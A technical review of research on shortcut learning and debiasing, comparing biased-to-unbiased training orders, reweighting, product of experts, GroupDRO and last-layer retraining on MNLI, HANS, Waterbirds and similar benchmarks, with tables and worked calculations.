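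Results on data outside the training set are better evidence against memorisation. The plain adapter's loss on the MNLI development set began to rise after about 100,000 steps, a common sign of overfitting, while the ordered adapter's loss kept falling. The ordered adapter also had higher ID and OOD accuracy. Lee and colleagues credit redrawing the training set at each epoch, which keeps the network from seeing the same examples every time. Random subsets would partly do the same, and the paper does not show a development-loss curve for random sampling.

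### Comparison with other debiasing methods

Lee and colleagues argue that emphasizing unbiased examples from the start does not suit parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). They applied six other methods to BERT-base with an adapter, using the same BERT-tiny as in their own method wherever an auxiliary model was needed. Focal loss needs no auxiliary model and gives more weight to examples on which the main network has low confidence. Annealed reweighting, from Utama and colleagues, gradually returns weight to the biased examples. Two of the methods add ordinary cross-entropy to product of experts to protect in-distribution accuracy.

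| BERT-base with an adapter | MNLI (ID) | HANS (OOD) | FEVER (ID) | FEVER-Symmetric (OOD) | QQP (ID) | PAWS (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 82.6 | 52.5 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 89.4 | 34.5 |
| Focal loss | 80.3 | 55.0 | 82.1 | 55.0 | 81.4 | 36.2 |
| Reweighting | 77.5 | 60.0 | 78.7 | 61.0 | 81.8 | 50.9 |
| Annealed reweighting | 78.3 | 56.5 | 80.2 | 58.1 | 79.5 | 49.8 |
| Product of experts | 79.8 | 62.7 | 73.6 | 56.2 | 82.6 | 44.1 |
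| Product of experts with cross-entropy | 80.0 | 54.8 | 78.3 | 56.5 | 86.3 | 39.8 |
| The same with bias experts | 80.7 | 58.5 | 81.4 | 59.8 | 85.1 | 45.4 |
| Biased-to-unbiased order | 84.1 | 64.1 | 87.2 | 63.8 | 90.5 | 39.7 |

Biased-first training was the only method that did not lower ID accuracy, and it scored best on HANS and FEVER-Symmetric. On PAWS, plain reweighting beat it by 11.2 points, and only focal loss did worse. Reweighting also had a slightly higher average over the three OOD tests (57.3% against 55.9%), but its average ID accuracy was much lower (79.3% against 87.3%). Its lead on PAWS may overstate how well it distinguishes word orders, because predicting "not a paraphrase" more often would raise PAWS accuracy and lower QQP accuracy, and both changes occurred here.

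The same methods do much better with full fine-tuning. Jeon and colleagues observed that an auxiliary model with three labels learns the shortcut more slowly than one with two, and begins to learn the task sooner. They therefore trained a separate yes/no classifier for each label, such as "entailment or not", and used these classifiers, called bias experts, as the biased model in product of experts. The next table compares their results for fully fine-tuned BERT-base, averaged over five runs, with the adapter results of Lee and colleagues. It also includes their figures for training on softened targets, with an auxiliary model and no shortcut specified in advance.

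| Method and kind of fine-tuning | MNLI (ID) | HANS (OOD) | FEVER (ID) | FEVER-Symmetric (OOD) | QQP (ID) | PAWS (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias experts, adapter | 80.7 | 58.5 | 81.4 | 59.8 | 85.1 | 45.4 |
| Bias experts, full | 82.7 | 72.6 | 85.6 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 58.1 |
| Softened targets, full | 84.3 | 67.1 | 87.6 | 66.0 | 89.0 | 43.0 |
| Biased-to-unbiased order, adapter | 84.1 | 64.1 | 87.2 | 63.8 | 90.5 | 39.7 |

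Softened targets with full fine-tuning beat the ordered adapter on every test except ordinary QQP. Their stated aim, to improve OOD accuracy without losing ID accuracy, is also the closest to that of the ordering, but the comparison on adapters leaves them out. The ordered adapter's advantage is its small size. If storing a full model for each task is feasible, these results favour softened targets, or bias experts where some loss of ID accuracy is acceptable.

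It is unclear why the older methods lose so much accuracy when applied to adapters. Product of experts, for example, lowered the adapter's accuracy on FEVER by 12.9 points, but one version of it with full fine-tuning scored 85.9%, slightly above ordinary BERT's 85.6%. Lee and colleagues argue that adapters learn slowly from unbiased examples, so a method that puts most of the weight on those examples from the first step leaves the network with little it can learn. The pilot results are consistent with this explanation. The number of training epochs may also contribute. Jeon and colleagues trained for 3 epochs, while Lee and colleagues trained their BERT baselines for 20, and a method designed for short training may overfit the few examples it emphasises when it runs for much longer.

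Results from a different laboratory suggest that debiasing does not have to damage PEFT. Li and colleagues applied five debiasing methods to LoRA on SNLI. Reweighting raised HANS accuracy by only half a point with either RoBERTa or GPT-2, and the best method for each model added 0.8 points with RoBERTa and 1.7 with GPT-2. Accuracy on difficult MNLI pairs hardly changed. RoBERTa, for example, scored 76.6% with reweighting and 76.4% with ordinary LoRA. The results support the view that older methods achieve little with LoRA, but they show none of the steep losses in the adapter comparison. Li and colleagues did not test ordered training, so their results do not show whether it would have done better with the same models and data.

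### Reversing the order

Lee and colleagues tested the direction of the order with LoRA on Llama.

| Order | MNLI (ID) | HANS (OOD) | FEVER (ID) | FEVER-Symmetric (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased to unbiased | 86.3 | 65.1 | 89.9 | 67.3 |
| None | 86.0 | 61.3 | 89.9 | 65.2 |
| Unbiased to biased | 85.7 | 59.8 | 83.1 | 59.4 |

On average, the biased-to-unbiased order scored 6.6 points higher than the reverse order on the OOD tests. The difference in ID accuracy was 0.6 points on MNLI and 6.8 on FEVER, an average of 3.7. Lee and colleagues report this difference as 0.6 points, which is the figure for MNLI alone.

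The large drop on ordinary FEVER data makes the result harder to interpret. A network that had only become more dependent on the shortcut should still do well on that data, because the shortcut still works there. The reverse order seems to have harmed learning more generally, perhaps because the network spent its first epochs on hard or mislabelled examples and its last ones on a narrow set of easy examples. This may also be why the reverse order scored 5.8 points lower than plain LoRA on FEVER-Symmetric. The comparison on MNLI is cleaner because in-distribution accuracy hardly changed. In that experiment, the reverse order scored 5.3 points lower on HANS than the biased-to-unbiased order, but only 1.5 points lower than no order, a difference that could be due to chance.

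The researchers conclude that starting with biased data is essential for good generalisation. The experiment does not establish this, because the order that starts with biased data also ends on a mix rich in unbiased examples, while the other order ends on mostly biased ones. A network's predictions tend to reflect its most recent training, so the final phase alone could produce the difference.

The row without an order does not settle the matter either. It is the ordinary LoRA model from the main experiments, which trains on the whole dataset in every epoch. It therefore differs from the ordered run in the amount of training and possibly in the total share of unbiased examples, as well as in having a constant mix. A better control would use each example as often as the ordered run does, but at a constant rate. This requires averaging the example's sampling probability over all *T* epochs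 and using that average in every epoch:

P̄ = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_T) / T.

The invented dataset has 9,000 biased and 1,000 unbiased examples. With α = 0.5, β = 1 and probabilities capped at 1, the average probability is about 0.50 for a biased example and 0.55 for an unbiased one. About 11% of the examples in each epoch of the control would then be unbiased, close to the 10% in the full dataset. If the ordered run scored higher than this control, the improvement would have to come from changing the mix over time.

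The random sampling test on BERT-large may come close to a matched control. With the settings above, a random half of the data has almost the same mix as the matched control, so the 5.7-point gain on HANS would come mostly from changing the mix over time. But this depends on the size of the random subsets, the value of α and the cap. If the schedule draws a fixed 5,000 examples with replacement, the matched control for the invented dataset would be about 19% unbiased, nearly twice the natural share. The gain could then come from using more unbiased examples overall.

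Even an exactly matched control would not show whether a benefit came from the biased examples early in training or the unbiased ones late in training, because the ordered run would still finish on more unbiased examples than the control. Testing whether the biased start matters would require all runs to end with the same final phase on the same mix, so that any remaining difference came from earlier training. The next section describes an experiment that controls for recency.

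*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) illustrates why the final phase matters, though it studies unwanted behaviour in language models, not shortcuts. It compares models trained on a large share of "misaligned" text (examples of such behaviour) early in pretraining, models trained on it late, and models trained on a constant high or low share. At the end of pretraining, the models that had finished on cleaner text behaved better when given prompts designed to elicit the unwanted behaviour. After fine-tuning, those models were no better than the models with a constant high share, while the models that had started on cleaner text were as good as those with a constant low share.

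Testing only at the end of pretraining would therefore have favoured the wrong schedule. If shortcuts behaved the same way, a high HANS score right after a phase rich in unbiased examples would be a poor measure of how deeply the network had learned the shortcut. The comparison is limited because biased examples mostly have correct labels and also teach the network something about the task.

No other group appears to have published a replication of the ordering result on language models, although Lee and colleagues have released their code. They tested models with up to one billion parameters, only on classification tasks, and leave bias in text generation to future work.

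## Why learning the shortcut first can help a network leave it

The reverse-order test on language models did not show whether the gain came from the order itself or from ending on a mix rich in unbiased examples. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that can separate these explanations, on a much smaller problem and with people as well as networks. Learners had the same number of trials with each kind of example in every order, and in one version all the networks also finished on the same mix.

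### A rule with two exceptions

The task is to sort eight cartoon bugs into "good" and "bad". The bugs differ in three features with two values each: wings, antennae and body pattern. One feature, such as the wings, gives the right label for six bugs and the wrong label for the other two. Using only that feature is the shortcut. The six bugs it labels correctly are the biased examples, and the other two are the unbiased ones.

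Training lasted five blocks of 48 trials, and learners found out the correct answer after each trial. Exceptions made up 60 of the 240 trials in every condition, but their timing differed. The condition with a constant mix is the matched control that the language experiments lacked.

Rubruck and colleagues trained one small network for each of the 207 people, on that person's exact sequence of trials. Each network had three inputs, 32 hidden units and one output, and started from very small weights. The researchers added random noise to the hidden units and chose the noise level and learning rate so that the networks' learning curves resembled the people's. They also assumed that 30% of a network's responses were random guesses.

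At the test, learners classified each bug twice without feedback. Rubruck and colleagues then worked out which strategy best explained each learner's answers.

| Order | Exceptions in blocks 1 to 5 | People: rule plus exceptions | People: rule alone | Networks: rule plus exceptions | Networks: rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased to unbiased | 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 | 65.3% | 22.2% | 51.4% | 19.4% |
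| Constant mix | 12 in each | 44.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Reverse | 24, 18, 12, 6, 0 | 19.4% | 56.9% | 29.2% | 58.3% |

The classification of any one person is rough because the test included only four trials with exceptions, but the differences between groups are large. People also classified exceptions more accurately after the biased-to-unbiased order, with odds of a correct answer about 2.5 times as high as after the constant mix. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), but a later experiment with 1,027 people found an even larger benefit.

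In the networks, the biased-to-unbiased order raised accuracy on exceptions by 7.1 points over the constant mix and lowered accuracy on rule-following bugs by 2.4 points. Without the random guesses, the gain would be about 10 points and the loss about 3. Six of the eight bugs follow the rule, so the gain and the loss almost cancel. The order therefore shifted errors from the exceptions to the rule-following bugs and left accuracy on the natural mix almost unchanged. In people, the same order improved accuracy on both kinds of bug.

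The gain holds across a range of learning rates and noise levels. Rubruck and colleagues tried 35 combinations, and in 34 of them the biased-to-unbiased order gave higher accuracy on exceptions at the end of training.

People who learned the exceptions had often used the rule alone first. Under the constant mix, 30.4% of those using the rule alone in one block switched to the rule plus exceptions in the next, compared with 11.5% of those using any other strategy. This suggests the shortcut can be a step towards the full solution, although people who find the rule quickly may just be better at the task.

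### Ending every run on the same mix

The final block could explain all of these results, because exceptions made up half of its trials in one order and none in the other. Rubruck and colleagues therefore retrained every network with a sixth block that was the same in all conditions and included each bug six times. They averaged the results over 20 repetitions, so the gain without the extra block is slightly lower here than above.

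| Difference from the constant mix | Without the extra block | After the extra block |
|---|---|---|
| Biased to unbiased, exceptions | +6.3 points | +4.0 points |
| Biased to unbiased, rule-following bugs | about −2.4 points | −0.1 points |
| Reverse, exceptions | about −12.9 points | +0.1 points |

(The two figures marked "about" come from the main run.) About a third of the gain disappeared, as did the drop in performance on the rule and all the harm from the reverse order. The remaining 4-point gain is the best evidence so far that the order itself can matter, because these networks had the same total exposure and the same final phase.

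Just 48 ordinary trials undid the harm from the reverse order. Lee and colleagues tested their language models without a phase of ordinary trials, so their reverse-order result may overstate any lasting effect.

The extra block does not show which part of the order helps. Networks in the biased-to-unbiased condition trained on the rule alone in block 1 and on a high share of exceptions in blocks 4 and 5, and either could explain the 4-point gain. A condition that began with the natural mix and then raised the share of exceptions would separate the two explanations, but there was no such condition. Forty-eight trials may also be too few to remove all effects of the exceptions in block 5. Training was short, so the gain could be an early advantage that would fade with more trials.

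The control applies only to the networks. People took the test right after their fifth block, so recency may explain part of their much larger differences.

### Compression and its reversal

Rubruck and colleagues explain the benefit through changes in the network's *representation*, the pattern of hidden-unit activity that each bug produces. Averaged over the eight bugs, neither of the other two features correlates with the label by itself. They matter only in combination with each other and with the rule feature. A network that starts from very small weights therefore learns the rule feature first. Its hidden units come to respond strongly to that feature and hardly at all to the others, so the eight bugs end up spread along roughly one dimension, an effect Rubruck and colleagues call compression.

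Compression makes the exceptions hard to learn. The updates to a weight depend on how active the units around it are, so a feature that produces almost no activity produces only weak updates. A block with many exceptions counteracts this in two ways. The network is confidently wrong on the exceptions, so each one produces a large error. And when half the trials are exceptions, following the rule is no better than guessing.

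They measured compression with the *participation ratio*, which estimates how many dimensions a set of points fills. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances of the points along their principal directions, then

PR = (v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …).

Points on a single line have a ratio of 1, and points spread equally over three directions have a ratio of 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 along the three directions give a ratio of 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the spread is in one direction.

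At the end of the fifth block, the average ratio was 2.37 with the biased-to-unbiased order and 2.27 with the constant mix, a small but statistically reliable difference. The extra spread was between the two exceptions, which lay further apart after the biased-to-unbiased order. The distance between good and bad rule-following bugs was about the same under both schedules. These measurements come from before the extra balanced block, so they may partly reflect the many exceptions the network had just seen.

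Across all 207 networks, those with a higher participation ratio tended to be more accurate on exceptions (r = 0.70). This fits the explanation but doesn't establish a cause, because any network that has learned the exceptions must represent the features that distinguish them.

Rubruck and colleagues used reaction times as an indirect measure for people, because someone who checks only the wings should take equally long over exceptions and other bugs. In block 3, where a quarter of the trials were exceptions in every condition, people in the biased-to-unbiased order were 14.7% slower on exceptions, compared with 7.8% under the constant mix. Starting with the rule may have helped them notice what breaks it, but they may also have slowed because people tend to slow down for anything unexpected, and they had seen only six exceptions before that block, compared with 24 for the constant-mix group.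 The reverse group, which had seen the most exceptions, slowed by only 2.6%.

### Learners with more to unlearn

If the biased-to-unbiased order works by reversing compression, it should help most when a learner starts with a compressed representation. To test this, Rubruck and colleagues first gave learners a different set of bugs. Half learned a one-feature rule, and the other half learned an XOR rule, where the label depends on whether two features match and neither feature alone predicts it. Everyone then learned the rule with two exceptions, either in the biased-to-unbiased order or with a constant mix. The networks kept their weights between the two tasks.

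After the first task, the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimensionality, was 1.09 in networks trained on the one-feature rule and 2.93 in those trained on XOR. The biased-to-unbiased order then raised accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points in the one-feature networks and 1.8 points in the XOR networks. The order also had a larger effect on people after one-feature training. In the last training block, 78.8% of people trained in this order used the rule plus exceptions, compared with 41.7% of those trained on the constant mix. After XOR training, the shares were 73.4% and 51.4%.

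These results support the prediction, but they do not show that learning a shortcut early is an advantage. Under the constant mix, networks that had first learned a one-feature rule finished training 3 points less accurate on exceptions than those that had first learned XOR. The additional benefit they got from the order was 3.3 points, about the size of that gap, so the order seems to have offset the harm of a simple start.

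A further control limits what compression can explain. Rubruck and colleagues repeated the experiment with the hidden layer frozen at its random starting weights, so that training changed only the output weights. The representation therefore could not compress, and its participation ratio was 3.36 in both groups. The training order now helped both groups about equally, by 11.1 points after one-feature training and 11.3 points after XOR training.

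The equal gains support the claim that compression made the two groups differ in the original experiment. However, training on biased examples first also helped the frozen networks a great deal, even though they had nothing to decompress. Compression may therefore explain why some learners benefit more than others, but not why the order helps at all. The sizes of the gains are not directly comparable, because the frozen networks needed starting weights 100 times as large. They also had no balanced final block, so some of their 11-point gain may come from recency.

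### How the bug task differs from shortcut learning

The test uses the same eight bugs as training, so a network can succeed by memorising the two exceptions. On HANS or Waterbirds, it has to correctly classify new sentences or photographs for which the shortcut fails, and fitting the unbiased training examples does not guarantee that it can.

When a rule has exceptions, the correct solution still uses the shortcut, because the learner has to keep the rule and add the cases where it doesn't apply. A bird classifier should instead ignore the background altogether. The order of training examples could affect learning exceptions to a rule differently from learning to stop using it.

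Exceptions are also common in the bug task, where they make up a quarter of the trials. In MNLI, Lee and colleagues used a word-overlap rule and found fewer than one unbiased example per thousand. Rubruck and colleagues note that when exceptions are rare enough, the accuracy the networks lose on the rule can offset their whole gain on the exceptions. By the calculation above, the loss and the gain already balance at one exception in four if training stops after the fifth block.

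The most important difference is in what can be learned from the biased examples. In the first block of the bug experiment, the rule is right on every trial, so the other two features add nothing to it. The case for putting biased examples first depends on the network also learning the task features from them, as it can from photographs of waterbirds on water. The bug experiment cannot test whether this happens.

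### Whether task features survive biased training

Last-layer retraining gives a more direct test. Kirichenko and colleagues refit only the final layer on balanced data, so the new layer can use only features that biased training has already produced. If those features are good enough, the retrained network should match one trained from the start with group labels. The table compares the two, using the group-based training method that Sagawa and colleagues introduced together with Waterbirds for the second network. All figures are worst-group accuracy in per cent.

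| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer | Whole network trained with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |
| MNLI, grouped by negation | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |

On the first three datasets, a new last layer does about as well as training the whole network with group labels, so the network must already have learned the necessary features. On MNLI, the only one of these datasets that Lee and colleagues also used, the new layer does 3 points worse. Average accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points on the first three datasets and by less than 1 point on MNLI.

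The same paper includes a case where the features a network had already learned were only partly sufficient. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture instead of shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested one such network on images that combined the texture of one object with the shape of another, it classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the entire network on those images raised it to 81.4%. A late phase that only reweights existing features would have left most of the gap between 21.4% and 81.4%.

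*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigates why retraining works even when the held-out data seem as unbalanced as the training set. The experiment varies the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the first stage of training and the retraining. It is in effect a two-phase schedule whose second phase changes only the last layer.

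Retraining helped when the second stage was better balanced than the first, and hurt when it was less balanced. Its worst-group accuracy was close to that of a network trained entirely on the second stage's mix, most clearly on CivilComments. The biased first stage therefore did little lasting harm to the features, which supports the premise behind training on biased examples first. But it had no evident benefit over using the better mix from the start. Retraining's practical advantage is that it needs group labels for only a small part of the data.

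Hill and colleagues also tested a different idea about compression. In *neural collapse*, a network's features for all the examples in a class bunch together around the class average. If most of the class follows the shortcut, the average will too, and the differences that distinguish unbiased examples could disappear. They found no strong evidence of this on four standard datasets, even after training for more than three times as long as usual. They used a different measure from the participation ratio, so the two findings don't conflict. Still, the near-total compression in Rubruck's 32-unit networks may be unusual in large pretrained ones.

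### Why a network can have a feature and not use it

A feature can survive biased training and still count for little in the prediction. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that a linear last layer favours features with high variance, and they argue that spurious features often are of this kind. Training the layer with gradient descent, or with the usual penalty on large weights, leads it to prefer solutions with a small total squared weight. If cₖ is how much a solution relies on direction *k*, measured on a scale where every direction has equal variance, and vₖ is that direction's actual variance, the total is

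c₁²/v₁ + c₂²/v₂ + …

If the background and the bird separate the training classes equally well, but the background varies 25 times as much, the penalty for relying on the background is one twenty-fifth of the penalty for relying on the bird. The participation ratio uses the same kind of variances as this formula, so in a compressed representation, every direction but one carries a large penalty.

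*Whitening* rescales the features so that all directions have the same variance, which removes the preference. It requires no group labels or knowledge of the shortcut. In an artificial dataset, Holstege and colleagues gave the shortcut five times the scale of the task feature and made it correct for 90% of the training examples. On test data without the correlation, whitening gave almost perfect accuracy as long as there were fewer noise features than training examples. With more noise features, accuracy dropped but stayed well above the ordinary classifier's. They also report improvements on standard benchmarks. Some reliance on shortcuts therefore comes from the scale of the features, which whitening can correct without reordering the data.

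### How a learned shortcut slows the task feature

Last-layer retraining is a way to examine a network's features after training. *Complexity Matters* tracked features during training, using artificial data in which the shortcut and the task are both logical functions of strings of +1s and −1s. With such data, researchers can control how much harder the task is than the shortcut.

The network learned the shortcut and the task feature in largely separate groups of hidden units. Units that had learned the shortcut mostly kept it, and other units gradually learned the task. Retraining the last layer worked mainly by reducing the weight on the shortcut units. The paper's theory suggests that in a small network the shortcut units could take up so much capacity that the network never learns the task. That would be a particular concern for methods that train few parameters.

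A learned shortcut also weakens the training signal for the task. Let ρ be the share of biased examples. Once one part of the network predicts as well as the shortcut allows, the signal for learning the task feature in the rest of the network is

4ρ(1 − ρ)

times what it would be without the correlation. The factor is 0.36 with 90% biased examples, 0.04 with 99% and zero with 100%. The reason is that the network already classifies the biased examples confidently, so they produce little error, and few other examples remain. With unlimited fresh data, the networks eventually learned the task even at 99%, but with limited data the delay led to worse final accuracy.

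This is a problem for a schedule that starts almost entirely with biased examples, because it suggests that the network soon stops learning about the task. The same reasoning can be extended to a later phase with a different mix. If the network learned the shortcut at share ρ and the new phase has a share *u* of unbiased examples, the factor at the moment of the change is

2[(1 − u)(1 − ρ) + uρ].

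This extension is not in the paper, and it holds only until the shortcut units adjust to the new mix. The table compares networks that learned the shortcut with 90% and 99% biased examples. The 17% and 68% rows show the two interpretations of Lee and colleagues' final epoch in the invented dataset.

| Unbiased share in the new phase | Signal after 90% biased | Signal after 99% biased |
|---|---|---|
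| 10% | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 17% | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 68% | 1.29 | 1.35 |

Raising the share of unbiased examples in the new phase strengthens the signal in both columns. Learning the shortcut more thoroughly beforehand strengthens the signal only slightly when more than half of the new phase is unbiased, and weakens it when less than half is. On this account, most of the benefit of a biased-to-unbiased order should come from the later phase.

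*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a related result for networks with one hidden layer. The label depends on whether two inputs match, and a third input is the shortcut. The network learns the shortcut first, at an exponential rate, and the shortcut then suppresses learning of the task. If unbiased examples are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on biased examples and 0% on unbiased ones, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the task if there were no shortcut.

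When unbiased examples are more common, the network can recover. In simulations with a large enough share, several hidden units picked up the task after about 500 steps, although the network never fully lost the shortcut. For a simplified model with one hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the time at which the task feature overtakes the shortcut. With *u* again as the unbiased share and *s* as the initial strength of the task feature, it is

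t = log(√g / s) / [2u(1 − u)g], where g = log[(1 − u)/u].

For s = 0.01, this gives about 13 units of training time when 10% of examples are unbiased, 59 when 1% are, and 404 when 0.1% are. In this simplified model, adding unbiased examples should save the most time when their share is very low.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's equations also suggest how raising the share of unbiased examples during training could help a network abandon a shortcut. The shortcut grows until its strength fits the share of biased examples. If that share then drops, the shortcut is too strong for the new mix, so it should shrink and suppress the task feature less. But they kept the mix constant in every run, so nobody has confirmed this for a changing mix. An initial biased phase would also make the shortcut stronger.

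Shortcut and task learning also don't always happen one after the other. In *Complexity Matters*, they overlapped when the task could be learned in small steps, each building on the last. Methods that use an early-stopped network to find unbiased examples did poorly in this case, and the overlap between the examples they picked and the truly unbiased examples stayed below one half. On such a task, a biased-to-unbiased schedule would have no clear shortcut phase to exploit and no reliable scores for sorting the examples.

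Training settings also affect how much a network relies on the shortcut. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) tracked individual units in networks trained on coloured digits. At a high learning rate, a unit's growing reliance on colour sometimes dropped abruptly after a single large update, presumably caused by misclassified unbiased examples. Rubruck and colleagues attribute a similar effect to concentrated exceptions, but here it happened without any reordering. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, with plain stochastic gradient descent on data modelled on those of *Complexity Matters*. Networks trained with Adam learned the task features better and relied less on the shortcut. Rubruck's networks and the theoretical results all use plain gradient descent, so the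 benefit of a particular order might be smaller, or absent, under Adam.

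## Evidence for other orders and for no order

Barbalau (2024), in *Curriculum-enhanced GroupDRO*, argues against training on biased examples first, because an easy-first curriculum imprints the shortcut on the network's weights early on. Some methods do this on purpose. FEED, which separates biased from unbiased examples, drops the examples with the highest loss after every epoch until only biased ones remain. Barbalau notes that this closely resembles a curriculum that selects examples by the network's own loss. Since FEED's procedure reliably produces a biased model, such a curriculum looks like a poor way to start training an unbiased one.

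Unlike a biased-to-unbiased order, though, FEED never brings back the examples it drops. The disagreement is therefore about whether later training can undo the early bias, and with what drawbacks.

### Pairing hard biased examples with easy unbiased ones

Barbalau's alternative builds on group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced together with Waterbirds. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while GroupDRO tries to minimise the loss of the group that is currently doing worst. On Waterbirds, the groups are the four combinations of bird and background. Each group *g* has a weight q(g), which grows with the group's loss L(g):

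q(g) ← q(g) · exp(ηL(g)).

The method then divides each weight by the sum of all the weights and uses the results to scale the gradients. The setting η controls how fast the weights change in response to the losses. For example, suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 2.0. With η = 0.1, the group with the higher loss has 1.2 times the weight of the other after one update, and 6.7 times after ten updates at the same losses. The corresponding measure at test time is worst-group accuracy.

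Barbalau first trains a copy of the network for one epoch and ranks the examples by loss, with the hardest biased examples and the easiest unbiased ones at the top. The first stage uses the top fifth of the unbiased examples and an equal number of biased ones. Each later stage adds another fifth, and the network trains for eight epochs at every stage. After five stages, it trains on the full dataset, still drawing biased and unbiased examples equally often.

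On Waterbirds, where about 240 of the 4,795 training images are unbiased, the first stage has about 48 biased and 48 unbiased images, and the fifth has 240 of each. The remaining 4,300 or so biased images appear only in the final phase. The hard biased images are meant to make it difficult for the network to link the background with the bird, so that it starts with no bias or a slight bias in the opposite direction.

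Half the examples are unbiased at every stage, and only the difficulty and number of examples change, so this is not a reverse order. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. CelebA refers to the celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour.

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
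| Ordinary | 84.1 | 69.1 | 95.1 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| GroupDRO | 88.8 | 78.6 | 91.4 | 89.0 | 70.6 |
| GroupDRO, easiest examples first | 67.8 | 49.4 | 86.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Barbalau's method, easiest biased examples first | 90.0 | 84.3 | 91.7 | 89.4 | 71.4 |
| Barbalau's method | 90.3 | 84.8 | 91.9 | 89.8 | 73.5 |

The full method beats GroupDRO by 6.2 points on the worst Waterbirds group, 2.9 on CivilComments and 0.8 on CelebA. Putting easy biased examples first lowered the score by 0.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.1 on CivilComments and 0.4 on CelebA. Avoiding them at the start therefore accounts for very little of the gain on Waterbirds, most of it on CivilComments and half of it on CelebA, though the drops on Waterbirds and CelebA are within the variation between runs. On photographs, easy biased examples seem to do little harm at the start as long as an equal number of unbiased ones accompany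 them.

On the two image datasets, the gain over GroupDRO could come from equal sampling alone, since Barbalau did not test equal sampling without the stages. The Waterbirds baseline is also weak. Kirichenko and colleagues report that GroupDRO reached 91.4% on the worst group, well above both the baseline's 78.6% and the new method's 84.8%.

Only the run with the easiest examples first resembles a biased-to-unbiased order, and it did far worse than ordinary training. But shortcut learning doesn't explain its CelebA results well. All three runs had the same average accuracy, 86.7%, and scored zero on the worst group, which suggests that the network gave every photograph the same label, whereas a network that relied on gender would label women as blond and men as not blond. Perhaps the easiest photographs came mostly from one class, leaving few examples of the other in the early stages. The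 CivilComments runs show the same lack of variation. The Waterbirds result is better evidence for Barbalau's argument because the network didn't give every image the same label, but there is no description of how long the stages lasted or what mix of examples they ended with.

### Biased first, unbiased first or balanced throughout

Zhao and colleagues more directly compared different ways of starting training. They used coloured digits, 98% of which had the usual colour for their class. The network had three hidden layers of 100 units and no pretraining. Each of the four runs lasted 200 epochs, and three of them differed only in the first 100.

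The shared second half used *gradient alignment*, which keeps the influence of biased and unbiased examples in a fixed proportion. An example's influence is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Let U be the sum of 1 − p over the unbiased examples in a batch, and B the sum over the biased ones. The method multiplies the loss on the biased examples by

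r = U / (1.6B).

A batch of 256 digits has about 251 biased and 5 unbiased examples. If p averages 0.98 on the biased examples and 0.30 on the unbiased ones, B is 5.0, U is 3.5 and r is 0.44. The five unbiased examples then have 62% of the total influence.

| Epochs 1–100 | Epochs 101–200 | Accuracy on unbiased test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Ordinary training | 73.6 |
| Biased examples only | Gradient alignment | 80.9 |
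| Unbiased examples only | Gradient alignment | 87.5 |
| Gradient alignment | Gradient alignment | 89.1 |

The run with a biased start did 8.2 points worse than the run balanced throughout, and 6.6 points worse than the run with an unbiased start. Recency can't easily explain these gaps, because all three runs finished with the same 100 epochs of balanced training. In Lee and colleagues' reverse-order test, the runs didn't end with the same training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that balance matters throughout training.

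Still, starting with biased data and then balancing it beat ordinary training by 7.3 points. The biased-to-unbiased order would have looked like a success if ordinary training had been the only comparison, as it was in most of the language experiments.

The biased phase may have done lasting harm, or it may only have used up half the run. Training a fresh network with gradient alignment for only 100 epochs would show which. The biased phase also had no unbiased examples, and according to the theory in *Complexity Matters*, a network that has learned the shortcut gets no further signal about the task from such data. A gradual schedule, or a biased phase of five epochs instead of 100, might do much less damage. Zhao and colleagues report no spread for these runs, though their similar runs varied by only about half a point.

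Their other results support increasing the emphasis on unbiased examples during training, but not leaving them out at the start. With plain reweighting, which uses fixed weights, accuracy on unbiased data rose quickly to a peak of 87.9% but fell to 79.2% by the end of training, compared with 88.6% for gradient alignment. The network soon memorised the few unbiased digits, so they no longer produced much error and the biased digits dominated training. Keeping the balance therefore requires changing the weights as training proceeds.

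### Starting with less weight on biased examples

Utama and colleagues' annealing method also favours unbiased examples at first, but its purpose is to protect in-distribution accuracy. Their auxiliary model tends to pick up several biases at once, so many examples lose weight. Annealing restores some of that weight, and the amount depends on *a*, the final power to which the method raises the auxiliary model's probabilities.

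Suppose the auxiliary model gives three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. If the correct label has probability 0.90, the example is biased, and reweighting gives it an initial weight of 0.10, which annealing with a = 0.8 raises to 0.17. If the correct label has probability 0.05, the example is unbiased, and its weight falls from 0.95 to 0.92. The unbiased example starts with 9.5 times the weight of the biased one and ends with 5.5 times. With a = 0, both would end at 0.67.

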